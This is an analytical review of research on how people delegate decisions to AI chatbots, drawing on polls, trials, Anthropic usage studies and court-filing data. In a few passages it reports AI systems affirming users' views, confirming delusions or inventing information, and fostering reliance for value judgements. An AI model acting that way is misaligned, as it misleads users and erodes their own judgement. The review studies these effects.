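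How a chatbot behaves may well affect how often people ask it for verdicts. The researchers reanalysed 95,405 messages from an earlier experiment, in which 1,015 people were randomly assigned to one of three chatbots for three weeks. One chatbot affirmed what users said, one challenged them, and a balanced one did neither. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. Because the assignment was random, differences between users are an unlikely explanation. Requests for verdicts also increased over the three weeks among people with the affirming chatbot. The increase with the balanced one was weaker and could have been chance, though the researchers don't report directly testing whether the two trends differed.

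In a second experiment, 520 people discussed a real decision, such as whether to accept a job offer, with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed it was a person. People who knew sought verdicts in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for the others. In the first message, before the AI had replied, the gap was much smaller (29.7% vs. 26.4%) and could have been due to chance. Much of the overall difference may come from how the AI responded, since the researchers had instructed it to imitate a person with the group that believed it was one.

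If chatbots' replies affect what people ask for next, a new model could, within weeks, change how much people delegate, and it would affect all its users at once. A survey of users' attitudes would probably give little warning.

### What people think they ask for

People are poor judges of how much they delegate to AI. Before donating their histories, the 52 participants ranked how often they had used AI in each of the eight ways during the past six months. Asking the AI to decide came fourth in their rankings but first in their messages, while asking for help in making a judgement came second in their rankings but seventh in their messages. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing.

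In most of their mistakes, participants ranked types of help too high or types of verdict too low. When they ranked a type of help among their top three uses, it was actually in their bottom three 40% of the time, compared with 12% for types of verdict. When a type of verdict was actually among their top three uses, they had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for types of help.

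Forgetfulness would probably affect both kinds of request, so embarrassment may explain part of the pattern. One participant felt "a little gross" on learning how often they had asked the AI what to do. The questionnaire's wording may also explain some of it. It described help with a judgement as "Help me get more information to make a judgment", which could apply to almost any factual search, whereas the classifier puts factual questions in a separate, ninth group. The classifier also counts a request to plan someone's evening as asking the AI to decide, although the person who typed it could reasonably call it help with next steps. The two measures also covered different periods, since some histories went back more than three years.

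After seeing their results, which included examples from their own chats, 51 of the 52 participants accepted them as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. This suggests that the gap isn't just a matter of definitions, though people may be inclined to believe a detailed analysis of themselves. Of the 52, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more. Asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they intended to rely less on AI for verdicts. The study did not measure whether they did.

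Cheng and colleagues cite other research with similar findings, including work on social media and *The efficiency-gain illusion*, by Yu and colleagues, which found that people underestimate how often they use AI. They also cite evidence that stigma makes people reluctant to share their chatbot conversations. That reluctance could have affected their own study, because 87 of the 139 people who qualified never completed it. If people with the most embarrassing histories were more likely to drop out, the true gap between what people say and what they do is larger than the study found.

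Under-reporting of this kind gives a poll low sensitivity, and a change in sensitivity between rounds would distort the trend. If asking a chatbot what to do becomes less embarrassing, more people will admit to it, and the poll will show delegation rising even if behaviour hasn't changed.

Anthropic could repeat the 52-person comparison on nearly 200 times as many people if it asked users how often they let Claude decide something for them. For its latest Economic Index report, it linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of up to 20 sessions from each, without exposing individual chats to its researchers. The survey was about work and asked, among other things, what share of their tasks AI could do on its own. These users still wouldn't represent the public, since only 12% of the linked sample were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

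### Handing over judgement

*Who's in Charge?*, which researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions published in January 2026, looks for cases where relying on AI could do harm. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Because a chat rarely reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes.

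The researchers took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and had Claude rate the rest from "none" to "severe". The rates below come from the summary Anthropic published alongside the study.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Rated moderate | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
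| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically relies on Claude to say what is right | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to delegation, and its moderate cases matter more than its severe ones. A conversation is moderate if the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions. Someone who lets Claude decide whether to sell their house has delegated a consequential decision, even if they make every other choice themselves. Moderate and severe cases together make up about 0.9% of conversations. The most common subject was personal relationships, followed by careers. Financial matters were also common, and legal and medical decisions came up less often.

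The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred and found them for actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In typical cases, people had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude, then came back to say they regretted it. This figure is a minimum, because most people who regret following advice have no reason to tell the chatbot. It also leaves out people who followed Claude's advice and were happy with the result, so it doesn't measure how many decisions people delegated.

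The accuracy of these ratings is hard to judge. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The initial filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

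### An increase without a known cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers couldn't compare that week with earlier ones. Instead, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

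The researchers couldn't settle on one explanation for the increase. Conversations about risky subjects, such as relationships, had become more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase. The timing roughly matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, the increase took several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared almost at once. Users may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

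The remaining possibility is a change in who rates conversations and why. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 600 of them because Claude made a mistake, and that 20 of the other 400 are potentially disempowering. Those 20 are 2% of all rated conversations. If a better model makes half as many mistakes, users will rate only 700 conversations, and the same 20 will make up 2.9% of them, an increase of almost half.

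Only data on all conversations could rule this out. Anthropic could run the same classifier on a random week of chats every few months and store the totals. It could then delete the conversations on schedule and still measure the trend.

The ratings also suggest that users won't report the problem themselves. Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. The pattern reversed when people appeared to have acted on Claude's output and regretted it, but people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

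### Whole tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tracks how often users hand over an entire task. It calls a conversation "directive" if Claude completes the user's task with little back-and-forth. Conversations are "automated" if they are directive or if the user mainly reports back results, such as error messages. They are "augmented" if the user learns from Claude, works on the task with it or asks it to check something. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the following shares of conversations for Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

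| Sample | Directive | All automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

People appeared to be rapidly delegating more to AI through August 2025, and in September Anthropic (2025) reported that automated conversations had overtaken augmented ones. The share of directive conversations then fell to 32% in November, when the trend from January through August would have put it at about 44%. In February 2026 the augmented share was 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, so automation had not started rising again.

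Anthropic thinks new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier chats, may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. But it also changed the model that classifies the conversations, from Claude Sonnet 4 in August to Sonnet 4.5 in November. It reports that such changes usually have modest effects, though even a modest effect could explain part of a seven-point fall.

The mix of users and tasks was changing too. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. It also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to hand over whole tasks than newer users were. An influx of newcomers could therefore raise the directive share even if nobody's habits changed.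 Long-standing users may have learned that working with Claude gets better results, or they may have been different from the start. The long-standing group also probably excludes people who were disappointed and left.

These shares also count delegated tasks rather than delegated decisions. In Anthropic's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. A long discussion about whether to leave a job could count as augmented even if the user decides based on Claude's opinion. Anthropic therefore introduced a separate measure of autonomy, which rates from 1 to 5 how much decision-making users leave to Claude. Between November and February, autonomy on the consumer chatbot increased slightly, but the share of automated conversations did not.

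For its latest report, based mainly on data from spring 2026, Anthropic changed its method again. It now samples conversations continuously instead of one week at a time, and it analyses ordinary chats together with sessions in the agent Cowork. The new data show how much results can depend on when conversations are sampled. Personal use rises from about 35% of these conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions and seek more investment advice. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

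The report also shows that delegation depends heavily on the product. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, than in chats and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people left more to Claude when doing the same kind of task. For example, producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chats and Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. If people move their most easily delegated tasks from chats to agents, the directive share of chats could fall while total delegation rises. This may partly explain why the directive share fell after August 2025, since programming was already moving out of the chatbot.

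### Agents that act for consumers

There are few figures on agents that buy, book, trade or file for consumers, and the closest available figures mostly describe businesses. *Learning curves* reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled as a share of traffic from Anthropic's API customers, most of which are businesses. This category includes software that proposes specific investments, but also programs that only keep human traders informed.

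Some people seem to build trading programs in their spare time, since quantitative trading, in which software follows mathematical rules to buy and sell, is among the Claude Code subjects that grow most at weekends. Anthropic's data doesn't show how many of those programs ever trade with real money. Nor does the surge in tax questions before the April deadline show how many people leave their tax decisions to Claude, because a person can ask about a deduction and still complete the return themselves.

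Better figures would have to come from the companies that receive the agents' requests. Zocdoc already registers the agents that use it, so it should be able to distinguish their bookings from those patients make themselves. If it published both numbers every month, researchers could track how quickly patients are handing over booking to agents, and they wouldn't need to read chats or rely on patients' memories.

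## How often does asking AI lead to acting on its answer?

About three-quarters of people who ask a chatbot for personal or financial advice later say they followed it. AI changes a smaller share of decisions than that, because some of those people would have made the same choice anyway. Nobody has measured the difference for real decisions about health, money or law. The existing evidence comes from polls of what people say they did, a British trial that followed people for weeks after a conversation, and experiments that compare choices made with and without advice.

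### What people tell pollsters

Gallup and West Health asked the most useful poll question, because it covers what people would otherwise have done. West Health reports that 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days did not see a provider they otherwise would have seen, because of something AI told them. The published estimate of 14 million people, about 5% of adults, depends on the number of recent users, which is unclear. If only 25% of adults are recent users, the estimate falls to about 9 million, or 3.5% of adults.

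West Health also reports that 84% of recent users "still saw" a provider. This seems too high for a single month, since KFF found that 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in a whole year. The 84% and the 14% who said they skipped a visit add up to nearly everyone, so the 84% are probably the people who answered "no" to that question, including many who may have had no visit to skip.

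Skipping a visit can be the right decision. Raynes and Maese report that 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. They also report that 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, which may have led some to see a doctor when they otherwise wouldn't have. The 14% figure therefore doesn't show whether AI reduces visits overall.

Of people who had asked AI about physical health in the past year, 58% told KFF they later saw a doctor or other provider. Of those who had asked about mental health, 42% said they later saw a mental health professional. About 12% of all adults asked AI about physical health and did not see a provider afterward, and about 9% asked about mental health and did not see a mental health professional.

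Adults under 30 who ask AI about physical health are less likely than users overall to follow up by seeing someone. In that age group, 36% had asked AI about it and 21% had asked without following up, so about 58% of young users didn't follow up, compared with 42% of all users. For mental health, the same calculation gives 57% of young users, almost identical to the rate for all users.

Not following up with a doctor is weak evidence that someone acted on an AI's answer. Someone who asks what cholesterol is may have no reason to see a doctor, and someone who stops taking a drug on a chatbot's advice may still see their doctor a month later. People who get health information from other sources also skip follow-up. In a later poll, KFF found that only 36% of people who use social media for health information said they follow up with a doctor at least most of the time, though the wording differs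 too much for a direct comparison.

Several companies have asked more directly whether people acted on AI's answers. Credit Karma's results are in the Miami Herald article. Credit One Bank (2026), an American credit card issuer, surveyed 1,000 adults through the online polling service Pollfish. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a British poll for the price comparison site Uswitch but doesn't give its sample size or method. *Many Consumers Turn to Generative AI for Guidance*, by New York's society of accountants (NYSSCPA), gives another result from BestMoney's poll.

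| Poll | What respondents said | Result | Share of all adults | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health and Gallup | AI led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen (past 30 days) | 14% of recent AI health users | About 5% | Probability |
| KFF | Did not see a doctor after asking AI about physical health (past year) | 42% of those who asked | 12% | Probability |
| KFF | Did not see a professional after asking AI about mental health (past year) | 58% of those who asked | 9% | Probability |
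| Credit Karma | Acted on AI's financial recommendations | 85% of those who asked | About 31% | Commercial, online |
| Credit Karma | Acted, and don't say they check first | 20% of those who acted | About 6% | Commercial, online |
| BestMoney | Acted on AI's financial guidance | 76%, probably of those who asked | 44% | Commercial, opt-in |
| Credit One Bank | Made a significant financial decision mainly on AI's recommendation | 20% of respondents | 20% | Commercial, opt-in |
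| Uswitch | Acted on a chatbot's personal advice "with no second opinion" | 18% of UK adults | 18% | Commercial, method not given |

Credit Karma's shares of all adults assume that 55% of adults use AI, as Consumer Reports found in 2025. BestMoney's 76% can't be a share of everyone it surveyed, because only 58% of them had asked AI about money.

Credit One's 20% is hard to accept as a national figure. Gallup found that only 13.5% of adults had asked AI for financial guidance in the past year. In Credit One's own poll, 26% had asked in the past year, so about three in four of them would need to have based a significant decision mainly on the answer. The question about decisions had no time limit, which could partly explain the high figure. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as "significant", and some may have counted automated investment services as AI tools.

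Estimates of how often people act on AI advice without checking it differ just as much. In Uswitch's poll, 43% of adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice and 18% had acted without a second opinion, or about 42% of those who asked. Credit Karma's figures imply 17% (20% of 85%). Uswitch's question covered more subjects, including some where checking would be excessive. A "second opinion" is also a stricter test than Credit Karma's "research", since someone who reads a web page after asking ChatGPT has done research but may not feel they have consulted anyone.

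People who check AI's advice can still end up with a bad result. Among people in Credit Karma's poll who had acted on AI's advice, 80% said they research it first and 52% said it had led them to a poor decision or mistake, so at least 32% said both. They may have checked badly or only some of the time.

A Fortune (2025) reporter may have mixed up two of Credit Karma's results. The Fortune article said that two-thirds of people who had asked AI for financial advice had followed it, but Credit Karma's article puts that figure at 85%. Two-thirds is the share of AI users who had asked for financial advice.

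### A trial that followed people for weeks

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what people do after a conversation with a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran it with 2,302 British adults recruited through Prolific in July 2025. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about their own situation, and talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to report how they felt and whether they had followed its advice.

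The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight, participants discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o. These groups differed in how much GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether it was told to give specific steps, and whether it received the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, discussed a hobby or interest.

Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two variations made no reliable difference. That increase is small, but the details came only from a questionnaire. Commercial chatbots that remember months of conversations might have a larger effect.

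People followed advice less often when the problem was very serious, though 62% of those with "very high" severity problems said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation. More than 60% of people whose advice had "high" or "very high" stakes said they had followed it. The researchers conclude that people do not rely on AI less when more is at stake.

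The data support a weaker conclusion, that some decline with higher stakes is more likely than none. The estimated effect of stakes was negative, with plausible values from −0.17 to 0.01. The rating is also an imperfect measure of stakes because it combines how consequential and reversible the advice was with how long it would take to carry out. For example, an exercise programme that takes many hours scores higher on time than a decision to stop taking a drug.

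Most of the advice was probably mild. The researchers gave GPT-4o examples of good, specific suggestions, such as avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed. They also used a second AI model to block potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, but only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. The 75% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people would follow dangerous advice.

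A 20-minute conversation can also contain many suggestions, and a person who tried one of them could reasonably say they had followed the advice. In a hypothetical case where a chatbot makes five suggestions and a person has a 25% chance of following each, independently of the others, the chance of following at least one is 76% (1 − 0.75^5). A high rate of following "the advice" is therefore compatible with people ignoring most of what a chatbot recommends.

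The hobby group's answers suggest that some people say yes because a researcher asks. Nearly 60% of the group reported following advice, although they had come to talk about a pastime. Some of these answers must be true, because GPT-4o made suggestions about hobbies too, and trying a new board game is easy. But the participants knew that the researchers were interested in the chatbot, and some may have wanted to give a helpful answer. Straight after the chat, all participants had also rated how likely they were to follow the advice. Stating an intention, which ordinary users aren't asked to do, can make people more likely to act on it.

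The results on well-being are another reason for caution. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who had discussed a hobby, but the two groups did not differ by the follow-up. Those who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps following any suggestion is good for people, or motivated people both follow advice and feel better. Some participants may also have given positive answers to everything, in which case the 75% is too high.

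### How far advice moves a choice

Experiments can avoid relying on memory by recording what people choose before and after they see advice. When the choice is a number, researchers often calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a homeowner expects a roof repair to cost $4,000. An AI estimates $6,000, and she sets aside $4,800. She has moved $800 of the $2,000 between her own estimate and the AI's, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

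In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that participants moved their forecasts an average of 41% of the way towards a personal AI's advice and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. These averages leave out cases where the advice was close to the participant's own forecast, because the percentages become erratic when the gap is small. A different method, applied to the same experiment, gave a higher estimate of 55% for the personal AI, with a margin of error from 36% to 70%.

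A weight of 0.41 could mean that everyone moved 41% of the way towards the advice, or that 41% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. For many consequential decisions only the second is possible, because a person either goes to hospital or stays at home.

In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), some 3,700 participants faced a choice of that kind. They set up a savings plan and chose between two fictional funds, earning more if they chose well. Both funds tracked the same index, but each was cheaper on one of two fees. One fund was always cheaper overall, though participants had to do some arithmetic to find out which.

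Without advice, 64% of people picked the better fund. That share rose to 87% when a chatbot recommended the better fund and fell to 34% when it recommended the worse one. Good advice therefore changed about 23 choices in 100, and bad advice about 30. If nobody deliberately went against the chatbot's recommendation, good advice persuaded 64% of the people who would otherwise have chosen wrongly (23 of 36), and bad advice misled 47% of those who would have chosen correctly (30 of 64).

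Warning participants that a chatbot belonged to a bank that might profit from their choice had little effect. The bank's chatbot was about as influential as the neutral one, and both influenced choices more than human advisers did. Financial knowledge didn't protect people either. Participants who chose to invest larger amounts tended to know more about finance, and over 87% of them found the better fund unaided, but fewer than half did so after misleading advice.

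The funds were fictional, so participants had no experience with them and nobody else to ask about them. A real saver might have heard of one of the providers or have a relative who uses it. These influences would probably make AI's advice matter less, but they could also make people feel safe enough not to check the advice.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which advice had no detectable effect on a decision that required participants to consult their own values. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated ChatGPT as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. But the average pledge was £25.80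 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

ChatGPT may have had little influence because it mostly agreed with people. It affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested a donation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors' suggestions. Agreement from an AI may still make people more confident in what they had already decided.

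The advice may have had an effect that the experiment didn't detect. Each average has a margin of error of about £4, and Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no difference as weak to moderate. Some people might also have raised their donation while others lowered it, leaving the average unchanged.

### When people resist

Having money at stake can make people less willing to ask AI. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could choose whether to see AI advice, and they requested it much less often when they stood to gain or lose money. The British trial could not have detected this effect because everyone in it had to talk to the chatbot.

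People who consider themselves experts may also tire of being advised. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, and the other received it on only some. Self-described experts accepted a larger share of the advice they received when they didn't get it every time, while less confident people tended to accept a smaller share. Experts who were advised on every decision accepted less of the advice as the session went on, even though it was always sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment.

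How well the AI justifies its advice also matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly. A chatbot that gives better arguments could therefore change more decisions, even if its recommendations and number of users stay the same.

### From a correct answer to a correct choice

Good advice about symptoms doesn't necessarily lead to good decisions. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed studies of how well each group judges whether a patient needs emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. Language models working alone were right 58% to 76% of the time, and ordinary people 47% to 62%. People might do better if they could see a model's answer.

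In a randomised trial in Germany, seeing ChatGPT's advice did not make people's choices about medical care more accurate. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 people a real patient's description of symptoms and asked what they would do. Half then saw advice from ChatGPT and half saw the result from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, before everyone chose again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, but went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT.

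Of the 299 people who saw ChatGPT's advice, 249 kept their first choice, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less urgent care. The published percentages imply that about five more people recognised an emergency and three more correctly chose to see a doctor. But ten fewer people recognised that the patient could manage at home, which cancelled out the gains.

Interviews with another 24 people suggest why. Some had been fairly sure a problem was minor until ChatGPT listed several possible causes, starting with the worst. They found the list confusing and decided to see a doctor quickly. Others complained that ChatGPT's advice was generic and ignored details they had already given.

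It is harder to say how often people did not follow good advice. The best measure would be how often people who were wrong at first switched after seeing a correct answer. Kopka and colleagues report this as 57%, but their counts, 38 out of 52, come to 73%.

Participants in the trial read ChatGPT's reply to a prompt that the researchers had written. This made the task easier than in real life because participants couldn't leave out an important symptom. But they also couldn't ask follow-up questions and didn't feel the symptoms themselves, which made it harder. The replies date from early 2024 or before, and current models may give clearer advice.

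ChatGPT's advice made participants in the German trial more likely to choose urgent care, while 14% of the recent users Gallup surveyed said AI had led them to skip a visit. Both can be true because the German participants saw one cautious reply, while the Americans chose what to ask and could keep asking until they felt reassured. Counting only skipped visits would miss people who saw a doctor unnecessarily because of AI advice.

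### What people would otherwise have done

Knowing whether AI changed a decision requires knowing what the person would have chosen without it. In the Bayreuth experiment, 87% of participants who received good advice chose the fund the AI recommended, but the AI had changed only about 23% of their choices. A pollster who asked whether they had followed the advice could report only the first figure. Similarly, if 75% of people follow a chatbot's advice about their health or career, it may have changed anywhere from almost none to 75% of their decisions.

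None of the available studies combines real decisions with a comparison group that received no advice. Gallup's question about skipped visits concerns real decisions, but respondents had to guess what they would have done otherwise. The British trial had no group of people with similar problems who received no advice. Bayreuth's experiment and the donation study had such groups, but the researchers invented the decisions. The German trial used each person's first answer in place of a comparison group, but someone without a chatbot might also have changed their mind after searching the web or calling a friend.

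A better study would randomize whether people see AI advice before or after they decide. Researchers could recruit people from a probability panel when they face a real decision, such as whether to see a doctor about a new symptom or which pension fund to choose. Each person would describe the problem in their own words, and a chatbot would write a reply. A random half would see it immediately. The rest would see it only after deciding, and until then could use any source except AI. For safety, the researchers would immediately show urgent replies to people in both groups and exclude those cases, so the results wouldn't apply to emergencies.

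Since the chatbot has written a reply for every participant, the researchers can count how many people in each group did what it recommended. If 70% of those who saw the reply did, and 58% of those who didn't see it did too, the AI changed about 12 decisions in 100, again assuming nobody deliberately did the opposite. Comparing only the number of doctor's visits in the two groups could hide this effect, because visits the AI prevented would offset visits it caused.

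Some people in the second group would ask a chatbot anyway. If a fifth of them did and responded as the first group did, the 12-point gap would be only four-fifths of the AI's full effect, which would be 15 points (12 / 0.8). The researchers would need to ask the second group about their chatbot use, or the study would underestimate AI's influence more each year as chatbots became harder to avoid.

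With participants' consent, the researchers could check what people did using appointment and account records instead of relying on memory. They should also ask what else people consulted and have them explain their choice in their own words. This would help distinguish people who deferred to the AI from those who weighed its reasons and were persuaded. About 250 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a 12-point gap, but detecting a three-point gap would require about 3,800 in each.

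The study would have to cover health, money and legal problems separately, because the experiments so far suggest that AI's influence varies greatly with the type of decision. For each area, researchers could multiply the share of decisions changed by the number of decisions people bring to AI. They would need to repeat the study every year or so with the chatbots then in use.

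## What do court filings reveal about people using AI in place of a lawyer?

Far more Americans are suing without a lawyer than before ChatGPT, and a growing share of the complaints that open lawsuits contain AI-written text. Court filings are the best public record of people acting with AI's help because they are dated documents that researchers can count and read, whereas someone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice leaves no record. However, filings rarely show whether AI influenced the decision to sue.

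### What people ask about legal problems

Many legal problems never reach a court, and the best evidence on those is a British survey. JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK through Prolific in December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 respondents had had a legal dispute in the past two years. Of these, 233 had used a chatbot for help with it, which is 16% of those with a dispute and 7% of the whole sample. Among people with a dispute, the rate was 26% for those aged 18 to 24 and 10% for those aged 55 to 64. The researchers set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but Prolific samples probably still overstate AI use.

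Seventy-seven people shared their conversations. Many asked about their rights over faulty goods, tenancy deposits or dismissal, or about what happens in court. Others asked the chatbot to write or improve a complaint letter. One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax, asked for "a script for me to say on the phone", and another pasted in an email from their own solicitor and asked for a plain-English version. These requests delegate little, but a participant who asked whether the chatbot agreed that they might have a medical negligence claim came closer to delegating a consequential decision. Because people chose which chats to share, we can't tell from the collection how common each kind of request is.

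Only 6% of the 233 chatbot users, about 14 people, had relied on AI alone. The chatbot users averaged 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (34% vs. 45%). If they would otherwise have consulted one at the same rate as everyone else, about 25 of them used AI in place of a solicitor, which is less than 2% of people with a dispute. This estimate is rough because chatbot users were younger and may have had different kinds of disputes.

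### Two studies of the federal courts

Two studies have measured the rise in self-represented ("pro se") cases in the US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, and *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million. Both aimed to exclude prisoners' petitions.

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
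| Self-represented party | Either side | Plaintiff |
| Share of cases before ChatGPT | About 11% | 11.33% |
| Share of cases after | 16.8% in fiscal 2025 | 16.94%, average since ChatGPT's release |
| Complaints tested for AI text | 1,600, with or without a lawyer | 12,842, all self-represented |
| AI text | 18% of complaints in early 2026 | 13.9% of freely written complaints since ChatGPT, after subtracting the earlier baseline |

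The final shares of 16.8% and 16.94% are close only by coincidence, because one covers a single year and the other averages nearly three. For fiscal 2025 alone, Cohen-Sasson's figure is 19.59%, and Shah and Levy get 19.92% from the same court database. Their 16.8% comes from a separate official table. The database also gives a higher starting point, of 13% to 14% in fiscal 2022, so each version shows a rise of about six points. This agreement makes a calculation error unlikely, but the studies don't independently confirm each other because both use the same records.

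The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before fiscal 2023 to 41,490 in fiscal 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly constant. Shah and Levy say this could be because the additional plaintiffs would not have sued without AI, or because some people stopped using lawyers and other clients took their place. Cohen-Sasson's data supports the first explanation, because 79% of the complaints that looked AI-written came from plaintiffs who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. For many of these people, AI may therefore not have replaced a lawyer.

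It is unclear whether growth has since slowed. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 self-represented suits "so far in 2026 (as of May)". If the count began in October with the fiscal year, as the earlier figures do, the pace is 44,000 to 50,000 suits a year, and growth has slowed from 32% to between 6% and 21%. If it began in January, the pace is at least 70,000 a year, and growth has sped up.

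### How the studies look for AI text

Shah and Levy ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The flagged share was 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The complaints came from a public archive that relies on uploads, mostly from lawyers, journalists and researchers, so people without lawyers are under-represented. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* treats the 18% as a share of self-represented filings, but the sample also includes complaints filed by lawyers.

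Cohen-Sasson scored the writing style of complaints filed by people representing themselves, and only in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. AI-generated prose tends to have sentences of similar length, a more varied vocabulary and certain words that AI uses often. The score ranks each complaint on all three features and flags those with a high average. Some people write like this without AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints flagged before ChatGPT. The remainder is 13.9% for freely written complaints and 4.3% for those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. For freely written complaints, a stricter cut-off gives 10.3% and a looser one gives 15.4%.

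### Correcting the detector's errors

Complaints from before ChatGPT reveal how often a detector raises false alarms, because it's safe to assume that people wrote nearly all of them. Pangram flagged one in 800, a false-positive rate of 0.125%. The correction for wrong answers in polls works here too:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

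If Pangram catches all AI text, correcting for false alarms changes the 2026 share from 18% to (0.18 − 0.00125) / (1 − 0.00125), or 17.9%. The false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. It could plausibly be as high as 0.7%, which would make the corrected share 17.4%. Sampling error matters more, since with 200 complaints it alone gives a range of about 13% to 24%.

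False positives barely affect the latest figure, but they have a larger effect on estimates of growth. Correcting for them lowers the 2023 figure from 1.0% to 0.9% at the lower false-positive rate and to 0.3% at the higher one. AI text therefore became either 20 times or nearly 60 times as common by 2026, depending on which rate is used.

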